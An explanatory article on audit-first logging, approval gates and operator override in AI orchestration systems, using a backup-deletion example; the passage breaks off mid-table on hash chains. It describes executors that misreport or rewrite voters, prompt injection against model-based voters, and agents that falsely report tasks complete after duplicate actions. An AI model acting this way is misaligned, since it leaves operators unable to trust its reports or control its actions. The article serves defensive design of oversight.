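# Audit-first command flow and operator authority in AI orchestration systems

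## What audit-first orchestration and operator authority mean

An AI orchestrator is a program, usually driven by a language model, that turns a goal into commands and sends them to tools, other programs or other AI agents. In audit-first orchestration, no command runs until a durable record of it exists. Operator authority means that the person responsible for the system can refuse a command, stop it, reverse its effects or take over the work. Designers often combine the two because both concern the steps between a model's proposal and a change in the outside world, but a system may have one without the other.

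### The agent loop and the case of backup set B-17

Suppose a server is running out of disk space and its administrator asks an orchestrator to free some. The orchestrator lists the largest directories, finds an old backup set labelled B-17 and proposes to delete it. The *command* is the single instruction with its exact arguments, "delete backup set B-17 on this storage system". "Free some disk space" is a goal that many different commands could serve. The *executor* is the component that carries out the command, here the storage service that removes the files. The *operator* is the administrator, who has authority over the running system and will have to explain the loss if B-17 held the only good copy of something.

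An ordinary agent loop puts very little between the model's choice and the executor. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools. One turn can contain hundreds of calls. In the disk example, the directory listing comes back as text, the model returns a delete command, the program runs it, and the storage service's reply becomes part of the next prompt.

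The growing prompt holds some history, but it is working material for the model rather than an audit record. Codex replaces it with a shorter list once the conversation passes a size limit, and Bolin's account of the loop describes no durable write between the model's request and its execution.

An audit-first loop adds that write. Before the delete command reaches the storage service, the orchestrator adds an entry to an *audit record*, which documents what the model proposed, who or what allowed it, what ran and what resulted, and is kept as evidence, not only for debugging. The orchestrator sends the command only after it receives confirmation that the entry has reached storage that will survive a crash. If the write fails, B-17 stays where it is. The record should therefore not be stored on the disk that the orchestrator is trying to clear. It is usually an *append-only log*, which accepts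 new entries and leaves earlier ones unchanged.

### Why a record is not control, and control is not a record

An orchestrator could write "delete B-17" to a flawless log and delete B-17 a moment later. An operator who reads the entry the next morning can establish exactly what happened, but she had no chance to prevent it.

Another program might show her a dialog box, drop the command when she clicks "refuse", and keep no record of the exchange. She would have complete control over B-17 that evening. But if B-17 were missing a month later, nobody could tell whether a colleague had approved a second request, what that request contained, or whether the orchestrator had reached the storage service without opening a dialog box.

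So operators need a record to check afterwards that a refusal held. The record also fixes the wording of a command before anyone decides on it, and shows the operator on the next shift what the last one allowed. In turn, the operator's authority makes an entry useful while there is still time to act on it. It also supplies the permission, which a plain activity log tends to leave out.

Sharma and Shah (2026) address that gap in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a proposed reference architecture for systems of many agents. They point out that conventional traces may capture every call and still leave an investigator unable to reconstruct which actions took place under a particular delegation. Suppose the administrator's orchestrator hands the disk job to a specialised storage agent, which deletes B-17. A trace can show each call in order, with times, but it may not record whether the permission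 to free space included permission to delete backups. Sharma and Shah present an architecture without test results, so their work supports the distinction between recording calls and recording authority better than it supports their remedy.

Kang, Yang and Amin (2025) also list the two requirements separately in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*. Criterion 9 calls for a record of all data flows, decisions and policy states, anchored to a verifiable ledger. Criterion 1 requires all critical decisions to be "supervised, validated, or overridable" by authorised people. They regard the ten criteria as interdependent and think that even human governance needs a record before it can be audited. But the "or" in criterion 1 leaves open whether someone must validate a decision in advance or only be able to override it, and these are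 quite different for B-17.

### Run unless stopped, or wait for authorization

There are two basic ways to give an operator a say over a command. In one, the orchestrator dispatches the command at once, and it runs unless the operator interrupts it. In the other, the command waits at an *approval gate* until a person or an automatic check allows it to proceed. Flores Montano (2026), in *Supervisory Primacy*, calls the first "execute-with-override-available" and the second "propose-pending-authorization". An *override* is any act by which the operator's decision replaces the system's, so refusing a command at a gate and interrupting a running one are both overrides.

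A command that runs unless stopped sets up a race between the operator and the executor. Let A be the time from dispatch until the damage is beyond repair. Let R be the operator's whole reaction time, which includes the delay before an alert arrives, the time she takes to notice it, understand it and decide, and the time the stop signal needs to reach the executor. The override saves B-17 only if

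R < A.

If the storage service needs three seconds to drop the backup's index and release its blocks, and the operator needs forty seconds from dispatch to effective stop, her stop arrives thirty-seven seconds late. If the command had instead been to copy B-17 to slower storage over six hours and then remove the original, she could easily have stopped it in time with the same button. The claim that "a human can always override the system" is therefore of little use without knowing A for the actions in question. For deletions, payments and sent messages, A is often very short.

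If the command waits for authorization, the inequality no longer applies, because the action does not begin until the operator's decision is on record. Waiting also leaves B-17 intact when the operator is asleep or the alert never arrives, whereas a command that runs unless stopped would delete it. This difference seems at least as important as the race itself, since a broken notification channel does not report its own failure.

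Some intermediate designs hold the command for a fixed period and then run it if nobody has objected. The operator at least knows how much time there is to object, but the system still treats silence as consent.

Waiting for authorization delays the work, so designers normally require it only for *consequential actions*, those classed in the deployment as needing human authorization, usually because they are hard to reverse or affect other people. If nobody included backup deletion in that class, the orchestrator can delete B-17 without asking anyone, however well the gate works. The gate also covers only the commands that pass through it. An orchestrator that has the storage service's password and can open a shell can reach the same files without going through the gate.

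### Where the two ideas come from

The recording rule comes from databases. In *ARIES* (March 1992), Mohan, Haderle and colleagues set out a recovery method based on write-ahead logging, which they described as an already widely accepted protocol. Under this protocol, log records describing a change must be on stable storage before the changed data may replace the old version on disk. After a crash, the database uses the log to restore the effects of committed transactions and roll back uncommitted ones. PostgreSQL's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* gives the same rule for a database now in wide use.

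An audit-first orchestrator borrows its order of steps from write-ahead logging, but it has a different purpose and different means of repair. A database log exists for recovery, so Mohan and colleagues allow old records to be discarded once the database has backup copies and no longer needs them to rebuild lost data. An auditor would want to keep them. The database log also holds the information needed to undo each change, whereas an orchestrator's entry such as "delete B-17" is not enough to restore B-17. This is one reason *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), whose agents must durably log each intention before acting on it, warns that write-ahead logging does not carry over to agents unchanged.

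Event sourcing, a pattern in business software, brought the log closer to an account of what happened. In *Event Sourcing*, Fowler (2005) describes it as capturing all changes to an application's state as a sequence of events, so that people can find out both the present state and how the application reached it. In Microsoft's *Event Sourcing Pattern*, the events go into an append-only store that serves as the system of record, the authoritative source for the data. An event here is something that has already occurred, such as an item added to an order. If the operator refuses a proposal to delete B-17, the application's state does not change, so a store of state changes alone could omit the proposal, but an audit record has to include it.

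The idea of operator authority comes from research on people who supervise machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, manipulators and sensors, and examined how the operator's role depends on the degree of automation. Their work produced a ten-level scale that runs from full human control to a computer acting without human intervention. The two arrangements above are close together near the middle of this scale. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time, so a human who doesn't respond blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the human.

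Five years later, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the jobs that such automation had created. The people in these jobs had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". They answered for the whole system, stepped in rarely and unpredictably, and were the backup when something failed. The operator who watches an orchestrator clear disks all week is in much the same position.

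Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the coarse single scale by asking which functions to automate as well as how far. They distinguish four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. An orchestrator might survey the disks and rank the candidates for deletion without help, but still be unable to delete anything on its own. Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. An administrator who once looked through the backups and chose one herself now judges a program's choice from the evidence it shows her, which is a different task and may call for different skills.

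Shneiderman (2020) objects to the scale for a different reason. Because it runs from human control to computer autonomy, it implies that more of one means less of the other. He separates the level of automation from the level of human control and argues that designers should seek high levels of both. Audit-first designs with approval gates assume he is right, at least for actions rare enough that a person can attend to each.

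### Supervisory Primacy

Flores Montano's May 2026 preprint combines the two requirements in one principle. He founded JM Automated Solutions and invented MILO, the patent-pending orchestrator that the preprint uses as its illustration, and he discloses that interest. The preprint has not been peer reviewed and reports no measurements, so it is best read as an inventor's description of a design. He leaves to "forthcoming work" the figures for how fast an operator can override under stress, how complete the record stays when processes die, and how faithfully investigators can reconstruct an incident from it.

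The design has three commitments:

1. For any consequential action, the system by default shows the operator the proposal with its reasoning and recommendation, and waits.
2. Every command goes into a durable, append-only log before dispatch, a pattern that Flores Montano calls "persist-before-deliver".
3. Eight integrity constraints, among them operator authority, independent oversight and an override that is always available, are to be compiled into signed builds of the software, so that switching one off would mean rebuilding it from source.

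Four mechanisms are to put these into effect:

- **Audit-first command and signal flow.** Commands travel to their targets on one channel and signals return on another, and the orchestrator records every message before delivering it.
- **Reflexes before fanout.** Fixed rules examine critical signals before the rest of the system receives them, and may halt the system before any person knows of the problem.
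- **Pre-execution gating.** A validator allows each consequential action, holds or blocks it with a plain-language explanation, or recommends a safer alternative.
- **A voluntary pathway for side effects.** The completion of one action does not set off the next, and a person has to come back in before any further consequential action.

For B-17, the orchestrator would log a proposal, perhaps recommend moving the set to cheaper storage, and wait for the operator. If the operator approved deleting B-17, that approval would not allow the orchestrator to delete B-16 as well. This is the design's biggest difference from the ordinary agent loop, where the result of each call leads straight to the next.

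The reflexes are an exception to the rule of waiting, since a halt needs no prior authorization. Flores Montano defends this because the log covers every halt and a resume command reverses it. His defense is convincing for a disk-cleaning job but less so for a physical process that can do harm by stopping halfway, and he acknowledges that nobody has validated the design against a certified industrial safety case. The commitments require the operator to authorize every consequential action, but one of the validator's three outputs is "allow", and the preprint leaves unclear whether the operator must still approve the action after that. If not, the action runs unless the operator again manages to stop it in time.

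The preprint argues most strongly that human control should be built into the system rather than left as a setting. In Codex, by contrast, the approval mode is a setting that, according to Bolin, can change mid-conversation. Compiling the constraint into the software makes it harder to switch off in a hurry, but it also moves some power from the operator to whoever builds and signs the software. MILO's constraints are so far a stated target for such builds.

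Flores Montano regards the delay that authorization causes as the central tension of the design. He therefore classes as consequential only those actions that come slowly enough for a person to deliberate over them, and leaves the classification to each deployment. But how grave an action is and how often it comes up are separate matters. Deleting B-17 may take three seconds and still deserve a long look, and an orchestrator may propose forty such deletions in a minute. The preprint gives no rule for actions that are both grave and frequent.

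## How a command is recorded before it runs

Flores Montano's rule that every command must be logged before it reaches its target leaves several questions open, including who may write to the log and what the orchestrator should do after a crash. Balakrishnan and colleagues at Meta discuss both in LogAct, which they built and tested.

### From the model's output to a result

LogAct replaces the usual agent loop with a shared log. Four components read entries from the log and append new ones, and each step begins when a component finds an entry meant for it.

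1. The *driver* sends the conversation to the model. It appends the model's answer to the log, and then appends the command contained in that answer as a separate entry, called an *intention*.
2. One or more *voters* read the intention, check it and append their votes. A voter can be a set of fixed rules or another language model.
3. The *decider* reads the votes and applies the current policy, which determines how many votes a command needs and from which kinds of voter. It then appends a *commit* or an *abort*.
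4. The *executor* waits for a commit, carries out the intention and appends the result. The driver reads the result and queries the model again. After an abort the executor does nothing, and the driver goes straight back to the model.

Every entry has a type, and the log enforces permissions by type. A voter can append votes but not commits, for example.

| Entry | Who appends it | Who acts on it |
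|---|---|---|
| Mail (a request or message from outside) | Users and other agents | Driver |
| Inference output (the model's answer) | Driver | Driver, and voters if they need it |
| Intention | Driver | Voters |
| Vote | Voters | Decider, and other voters if they need it |
| Commit | Decider | Executor |
| Abort | Decider | Driver |
| Result | Executor | Driver |
| Policy | Privileged administrators | All components |

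An operator can therefore send mail to redirect the work or, with administrator rights, change the policy. But mail is a poor way to stop a command that is already running, because a driver waiting for a result holds new mail until its next call to the model. For example, a message reading "keep B-17" would not interrupt a deletion already under way.

LogAct's policy determines whether a recorded command is also checked before it runs. The setting called "on by default" commits every intention without waiting for votes, so the deletion of B-17 would be fully recorded but not checked. Other settings accept the first vote that arrives, or require particular kinds of voter to agree.

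The outside system can change between the vote and the command's execution, which limits what a voter can usefully check. If a voter approves the deletion because it has seen a second copy of B-17, another program could still remove that copy before the executor starts. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that voters should judge the logic of the command, not the current state of the outside system. A safer command would be "delete B-17 only if the second copy passes its checksum", which the storage service would check at the moment of deletion.

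Where the log is stored also matters. LogAct can hold the log in memory, but a crash would erase it, so that version would not count as audit-first. A log in a local database survives a restart but not the loss of the machine. The third option is a remote database.

### The log entries for B-17

Suppose that the policy for deletions requires two approvals, one from a rule-based voter and one from a voter that asks the administrator and appends her answer. LogAct's own voters are rules and models, but a voter that waits for a person would fit into the same place. Leaving out the directory listing, which would have gone through the same steps earlier, the log of an approved deletion might look like this:

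| Position | Type | Appended by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Mail | Administrator | Free some disk space |
| 42 | Inference output | Driver | B-17 is the largest old backup set, so delete it |
| 43 | Intention | Driver | Delete backup set B-17 on this storage system |
| 44 | Vote | Rule-based voter | Approve 43: names a single set in the backup area |
| 45 | Vote | Administrator's voter | Approve 43 |
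| 46 | Commit | Decider | Run 43 |
| 47 | Result | Executor | Storage service reports B-17 deleted |

If the administrator refuses, the first four entries stay the same and the log continues differently:

| Position | Type | Appended by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Vote | Administrator's voter | Reject 43: may be the only good copy |
| 46 | Abort | Decider | Do not run 43 |
| 47 | Inference output | Driver | Move B-17 to slower storage instead |
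| 48 | Intention | Driver | Copy B-17 to slower storage |

The model receives the refusal and can propose something else, which needs its own votes. Entry 47 in the first table is only the executor's report, and the log contains no independent evidence that the files are gone.

### What a crash leaves behind

What a crash does depends on how far the command had got.

| Moment of the crash | Last relevant entry | State of B-17 |
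|---|---|---|
| Before the append of the intention | Mail or inference output | Intact |
| After the append, before the decision | Intention, perhaps with votes | Intact |
| After the commit, before the effect | Commit | Intact |
| After the effect, before the result | Commit | Deleted |

A crash before the append does no damage. If the model's answer was already in the log, a restarted driver can extract the command from it. If not, the driver has to query the model again, and the model may now choose B-12.

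Once the intention is in the log, the voters and the decider can resume where they stopped. Each saves its state from time to time, and when it restarts, it reloads the last saved version and reads the log forward from there. If two deciders run at once, they apply the same policy to the same votes and reach the same decision, and the executor ignores the second commit.

Running two drivers at once would be more dangerous, because each would ask the model for commands. This can happen when a driver loses its network connection, a replacement starts, and the original then reconnects. A new LogAct driver therefore begins by appending an entry that makes it the only valid driver. If that entry is at position 49 and an intention from the old driver is at position 50, every component has to ignore entry 50.

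A crash after the commit can leave the log ambiguous. The last two rows of the table have opposite outcomes but the same log, which ends at entry 46, so no one can tell from the log whether B-17 still exists. Writing the result before the deletion would not help, because a crash between the two could leave a record of a deletion that never happened. Adding a "starting now" entry would not help either, because a crash could still occur between that entry and the deletion.

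The gap exists because the log and the storage service are separate systems that cannot both save a change in one step. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same limit in *L3M* for their agent runtime, built at Amazon. They write that an effect and the record of its result "remain two operations", so a crash between them may leave a call that someone has to reconcile or safely repeat.

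Familiar recovery methods require more control than an orchestrator has. Write-ahead logging works for a database partly because one program controls both the log and the data. Replicated services run the same commands on several machines, each with its own full copy of the state, so a new machine can replay all the commands from the start. An orchestrator that did this would send the storage service every old deletion again. To restore a checkpoint, it would need a snapshot of the storage service and of everything else the agent can change, and restoring it would undo other people's work along with the agent's. Balakrishnan and colleagues reject both replay and checkpoint restoration for these reasons.

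The system provides only *at-most-once* execution, so the executor does not retry an unfinished command after a restart. Instead, it appends a special result recording the restart, which the driver passes to the model. The model can then propose listing the backup sets to look for B-17, and voters check that command and any later repair in the usual way. The new executor must also cut off the old one's access to the storage service, unless the service tolerates repeated calls.

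Under this rule, the storage service may never receive the deletion. That risk is acceptable for B-17, because a disk that stays full for another ten minutes is much easier to fix than a lost backup. It would be harder to justify for a command to shut a valve.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested recovery on a job that computed a checksum for each of 2,000 folders. They repeated the job until the eighth run exceeded a three-minute limit, then gave that run's log to a recovery agent. The agent found that 1,184 folders were finished and that the original code was wasting time by listing and sorting every file. After about half a minute of inspection and testing, it completed the other 816 folders in 0.36 seconds. The test shows that a model can make good use of the log, but it was a single run, and the prompt had told the agent to avoid repeating work and to fix obvious causes of delay. The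 job was also low-risk, since computing a checksum twice does no harm. Balakrishnan and colleagues offer no firm guarantee that model-led recovery will leave a system in a clean state.

### Checking, repeating and undoing

After a crash, the first request may have finished, may have been lost, or may still be on its way. Checking whether B-17 still exists, and repeating the command if it does, usually works in the first two cases but may not in the third.

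Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem. Suppose a request times out at time *t*₀. In one world it has been lost. In the other it is only late and takes effect at *t*₀ + δ. Let λ be the delay before a change becomes visible to someone checking. A recovery procedure that always finishes the job in the first world must send the request again within some time *T*. But if

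δ > *T* + λ,

the two worlds look identical throughout that time. The procedure therefore sends the request again in the second world too, and the action happens twice.

Waiting would solve this if the service guaranteed a maximum request time Δ. The orchestrator could wait until *t*₀ + Δ + λ and then check. Few services document such a limit, according to Li, and any assumed limit will sometimes be wrong if a small share of requests takes very long.

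The effect of repeating a command depends on its wording. Deleting B-17 twice normally has the same effect as deleting it once, which makes the command *idempotent*. But with "Delete the oldest backup set", the repeated request could remove B-17 and the late original could then remove B-18. Even deleting B-17 by name becomes risky if someone reuses the name before the second request arrives.

A service can make almost any command safe to repeat by accepting an *idempotency key*, a label that stays the same on every attempt. The service acts on each key at most once and returns the original outcome for later attempts. The orchestrator can then keep sending the command until it gets an acknowledgement. Li proves that this produces exactly one effect even if the network delivers a request late or twice, provided an interrupted batch resumes where it stopped.

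Li tested nine recent models as agents in 25,930 episodes on six simulated services, introducing faults such as lost replies and late requests. When only the reply was lost, the strongest models checked first and almost never repeated the action (0.5% of episodes). When the request was still in flight, they made the same check, found nothing and caused a duplicate in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of episodes. These figures measure how agents respond once a fault has occurred, not how often such faults occur in real services.

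Offering a key on every write cut duplicates across the tested conditions from 28% to 4%. In each remaining case, the agent had left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry. When a separate program attached the keys, 99% of episodes ended with every required effect happening exactly once. So it seems better to have ordinary software attach the keys than the model. Without a key, an agent can do little about a late request except report the uncertainty or ask a person.

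Li also found that the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate. This is more worrying for auditing, because someone who read only the agent's final report would have had no reason to look further.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a rounded time. A retry would then get a new key if it fell into the next time interval or if the model worded the request slightly differently. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *ACRFence* that agents restored from a checkpoint do write subtly different requests, and that servers treat them as new.

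An audit-first system could avoid both problems by storing the key in the intention and reusing it. In LogAct, the model writes a new intention to repeat a command after a crash, so the driver would have to copy the old key into the new intention.

If an unwanted command has already taken effect, the remaining option is a *compensating action*, such as restoring B-17 from a second copy. If there is no second copy, no compensating action can bring B-17 back. A compensating action is also a new action that does not erase the old one. Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, points out that other systems may have reacted to the change before anyone reversed it. For example, a nightly job might have failed or a customer might have received an alert while B-17 was missing. He also warns that a reported failure does not prove that nothing changed, since a service may do half the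 work before it returns an error.

Flores Montano writes in the Supervisory Primacy preprint that if the process ends between dispatch and execution, "replay reconstructs exact state". This is plausible for the orchestrator's record of what it proposed and what the operator allowed, as long as the log survives and the program rebuilds that record deterministically. It does not hold for the state of the storage service. The restarted orchestrator cannot determine whether the process died before the deletion or just after it, because the log would be the same in both cases.

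Replay can establish only that the administrator authorized the deletion and that its outcome is unknown. To find out more, the orchestrator would need a storage service that accepts idempotency keys or can return the outcome of a particular request, but the preprint describes neither feature.

### When the executor goes wrong

So far we have assumed that the executor may fail but accurately reports what it did. Balakrishnan and colleagues also consider an executor that does harm or misreports what it did, because it runs code that a language model wrote.

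They define two properties. Let *I*₁, …, *I*ₙ be the committed intentions in order, and let *E*ₖ be the state of the outside world after the first *k* of them. The log and the world are *consistent* if every *E*ₖ is what faithful execution of *I*₁, …, *I*ₖ would have produced. The world is *safe* if every *E*ₖ satisfies a set of rules *S* chosen by the administrator, such as "every backup set keeps at least one good copy". Real voters make mistakes, so what they enforce is only an approximation of *S*. (The full definitions also allow for changes that other people and programs make in the meantime.)

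**The voters approve a bad action.** A rule might allow the deletion of any backup older than ninety days, with no exception for B-17, the only good copy. The executor deletes it and accurately reports doing so. The paper calls this the benign and common case, but adds that it can still be disastrous if the voters' rules are far from what the administrator wanted. It is benign only in that the log remains accurate and the voters can still block the next command.

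Approved code might alter the executor so that it reports deletions it never made, or deletes B-16 along with B-17 and reports only B-17. The votes and commits would still look correct, but the log would no longer match the storage. An investigator could compare the log with the storage service's own records. This is harder when other people and scheduled jobs change the same storage, since one of them may have deleted a missing backup.

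**The executor gains influence over the voters.** Approved code might replace a voter or rewrite its rules, and the voter would then approve everything. This is the worst case because the log could still accurately record what happened while the approvals in it were worthless.

LogAct isolates its components mainly to prevent this last failure. The voters and the decider run where the executor cannot reach them, and they have separate identities, so the log rejects any vote the executor tries to append. The executor runs in a sandbox with access only to the production systems it needs. In the full design, the executor cannot reach the driver either.

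Voters that use a language model have no direct access to the outside systems by default, because a file inside B-17, for example, could contain text written to manipulate them (prompt injection). This protection is incomplete, because the model-based voter in the tests read the results of earlier actions, which could contain such text. The policy in that test also let either the rules or the model approve a command, so a manipulated model could have approved a command the rules rejected. No extra attacks succeeded in that test, but requiring both to approve would be safer.

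Isolation protects the votes more than it protects B-17. If the executor's password lets it delete any backup, the log's permissions cannot stop it from doing so without a commit. The rule that "the executor runs only what is committed" therefore depends on the executor obeying it. Limiting the password to the current task would reduce the damage if the executor broke the rule.

### What each system treats as the source of truth

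Other designs also log what an agent does, but they use the log differently. The important difference is which record the system treats as correct when two records disagree.

| System | Source of truth | What it records around an action |
|---|---|---|
| LogAct | Shared log | Intention and commit before the action, result after it |
| ESAA | Event log, from which it derives the project's status | Proposals and file changes, in an order the paper leaves unclear |
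| ActiveGraph | Event log, from which it derives a graph of objects | Requests and responses |
| L3M | Append-only log stored in Git | Everything that authorizes an action, before the action starts |
| Durable workflow engines | The workflow's code and the history of its steps | Results of steps, so that a restart can reuse them |
| Hooks on an existing agent | The agent's own loop | The command, before the tool runs |

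In ESAA, a system for software projects, agents cannot write files themselves. They return structured proposals, and an ordinary program validates them, makes the changes and records events. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) states that the system records an event before any irreversible effect. But in the paper's list of processing steps, the program writes the files before it appends the events. A crash between those two steps would leave a changed file with no event to explain it, which the audit-first rule should prevent.

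ESAA can rebuild the project's status from the log and check it against the stored version by comparing their hashes, which are short digital fingerprints. Both of the paper's case studies passed this check. But the larger one, with four models and 86 events, used a reduced set of event types that left out file writes, on the grounds that a reader could infer them. Matching hashes show that the status agrees with the log, but not that the log records every file the program changed.

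*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system with no central orchestrator. Small pieces of code watch a graph of objects, react to changes and add new events. Each event can include a reference to the event that caused it. In a demonstration, the system researched three companies using prerecorded responses. Its 103 model calls and 48 tool calls produced 671 events, and a reader could trace a claim in the final memo back to the model call behind it.

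This would help an administrator find out why the system classified B-17 as obsolete. But it also lets each event trigger the next, which Flores Montano's design rules out for consequential actions. ActiveGraph guards against runaway chains by setting a budget for events, calls, time and money.

L3M is closer to LogAct. A single component writes the log, decides what the agent should do next, and stores that decision before it starts any tool or sends any message. After a crash, the next process treats unfinished work as interrupted. Eisenach and colleagues say that this recovers the conversation but does not make outside services act exactly once.

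Durable workflow engines such as Temporal and Restate predate these agent systems. They save the results of completed steps, and after a crash they rerun the workflow's code, using the saved results instead of repeating the steps. Balakrishnan and colleagues object that developers must define the workflow and its compensating actions in advance, whereas an agent decides what to do as it goes along. This objection seems weaker for the workflow than for the compensating actions. The workflow can be a fixed loop that calls the model and runs the tool it selects, and an engine could save each model response as a step. But nobody can write a compensating action in advance for a command that the model has not yet generated.

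Hooks are probably the easiest way for a team that already has an agent to record commands before they run. A hook is code that the agent runs at a set point, such as just before a tool call. Balakrishnan and colleagues used hooks to make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write each command to the log and wait for a vote. They call this a bare-minimum integration. Claude Code's loop still controls what happens next, the driver and the executor are not separate, and recovery agents have less history to read. LogClaw, the harness they wrote from scratch, removes these limits.

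Recording a command before it runs does not always require a new architecture. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 design decisions for the software around a model and checks them against Joshi's desktop program, Crewroom. In tests with scripted model replies, Crewroom followed its rule that side effects must be logged before they run. It failed 14 of the 30 items, including "A stop that is true everywhere", although that item's central rule, that no new tool or request starts after a stop, held in tests. These are Joshi's own tests, but they suggest that a program can log correctly and still have faults in how it stops.

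### What replay can reproduce

A language model may give a different answer each time it receives the same prompt. Developers nevertheless often promise "deterministic replay" of an agent's work, and Nakajima separates seven things this could mean:

| What stays the same | In the case of B-17 |
|---|---|
| Bytes | The stored log file is identical |
| Trace | The same entries appear in the same order |
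| Projection | The entries lead to the same picture, with B-17 listed as deleted |
| Path | The same model and tool calls happen in the same order |
| Decision | The agent again concludes that B-17 should go |
| Execution | The program runs again on saved responses, without contacting the model or the storage service |
| Environment | The storage service really is in the state that the log implies |

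Most systems handle the model's randomness by saving its answers. ActiveGraph stores each answer under a fingerprint of the full request and returns it when the same request comes up during replay. In strict mode, it runs its code again and stops at the first event that differs from the record. In the default mode, a changed prompt produces a new fingerprint and so a new call to the model. Nakajima states in *The Log is the Agent* that only the replay is deterministic and that a new run of the agent may go differently.

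An investigator can thus use replay to see what the model answered on the night B-17 disappeared, but not why it gave that answer or how often it would give it again. The exact request may also be hard to recover, because L3M adds short notes to each request, depending on the model that will receive it, and does not log them.

Files are easier to restore, provided the system was tracking them. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a tool that returns saved model answers and tool results without repeating the calls, and resets the agent's working files to an earlier version. The tool restores only the files it tracks, so it would not bring back a backup set on a separate storage service.

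Nakajima later tested his claims about ActiveGraph on 5,540 of its logs. He considered all 317,296 points where a log could be cut and the run continued from there. At every point, the earlier entries were enough to rebuild the system's internal state. But continuing was unsafe at 36,251 of them, which fell between a request to the model and its response. In 24 runs, the log had actually ended at such a point, with a request left unanswered. Another 120,969 points were safe only if the system reused the saved responses instead of repeating the calls.

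These were logs of synthetic experiments on one family of software, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Nakajima also examined 121 cases in which a run had branched off from an earlier one. The shared history matched perfectly in all of them, but none had branched after a call to an outside service, so they provide little evidence about a case like B-17. He tested that situation separately, using a single offline stand-in for the service.

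He also found that if two pieces of code react to the same event and write different values to the same place, the final value depends on which runs last. Replaying the old log always gives the old value, so this problem may stay hidden until a developer changes how the system schedules its work.

*Faramesh* (2026) proposes an authorization system with a more limited kind of replay, which checks what decision a different policy would have produced for a recorded command. It runs neither the model nor any tools. After losing B-17, the administrator could write a stricter rule for deletions, run it against last month's commands, and see whether it would have stopped that deletion and how many harmless ones it would also have blocked.

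## How the record is kept complete and protected from alteration

Administrators need a log they can trust, whether they are testing a stricter policy against last month's commands or checking who allowed the deletion of B-17. The log must have an entry for everything the orchestrator did, and those entries must be unchanged since the orchestrator wrote them. Cryptography protects well against altered entries but offers almost no protection against missing ones.

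### What an entry should contain

For the deletion of B-17, a useful record might hold the following:

| Part of the record | Content for B-17 |
|---|---|
| Exact command | Delete backup set B-17 on this storage system, with every argument as sent |
| Agent | The disk orchestrator, with the versions of its program and tools |
| Person it acts for | The administrator, her role and the limits of her permission |
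| Policy | The version in force and the verdict of each rule |
| Evidence at the time | The directory listing, the age of B-17 and the result of the search for a second copy |
| Decision | Who approved or refused, when, and the wording they saw |
| Result | The storage service's reply or error message |

The result arrives last, so these parts are usually spread across several linked entries. The exact arguments matter because an entry such as "backup cleanup approved" could refer to either B-17 or B-18. The evidence protects people from being judged in hindsight. If the second copy is found to be corrupt a month later, the record can show that the administrator had good reason to trust it when she approved the deletion.

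*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) divides each entry in the record into eight fields. The command the model proposed is stored separately from the command that ran, so an investigator could see, for example, that an intermediate program had changed "B-17" to "B-1*". The entry also includes hashes of the documents the model had read. For delegated work, it identifies the requesting agent and the scope of that agent's authority.

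*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to link each event to the authority behind it. At the start of each piece of work, the runtime creates an object that lists the organization, the user and their role, the data and tools they may use, and an expiry time. Every log entry refers to this object, and the runtime refuses any access without one. It also logs each refusal, with the rule the request broke. The design has not yet been tested under real load.

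A debugging trace may contain many of the same facts as the audit record, but engineers collect it to find faults in their own system. They may keep only a sample, and they can edit or delete it. This does no harm while only they use the trace, but it becomes a problem when others need the trace to settle a dispute involving those engineers.

Authorization decisions can also be hard to find in traces. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in a synthetic log and looked for the check that had evaluated the harmful command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one. But Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote both the incident and the queries, and compared their system with plain text logging, not with a mature tracing product.

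The model's own account of its reasons is even weaker evidence. An explanation is also model output, and it can sound right without having caused the choice. Nor can it serve as permission, since "B-17 appeared obsolete" doesn't show that anyone allowed B-17's deletion. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the record because it varies between providers and versions, may contain private material, and may be covered by a provider contract that forbids customers to log it. Keeping the reasoning as a clue for investigators could still be reasonable, as long as nobody mistakes it for a record of what happened.

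### The hash chain

A hash function always gives the same fingerprint for the same data, and an unrelated one if the data changes even slightly. For a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the *i*-th entry, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value.

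Suppose the administrator refused to delete B-17 but a faulty executor deleted it anyway. The engineer responsible for the executor then changes "refuses" to "approves" in the log. The table uses short invented hashes.

| Entry | Original hash | After the edit, with h_2 recomputed | After rebuilding the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| e_1: Orchestrator proposes deleting B-17 | 3f9a | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| e_2: Administrator refuses (later "approves") | c204 | 71be | 71be |
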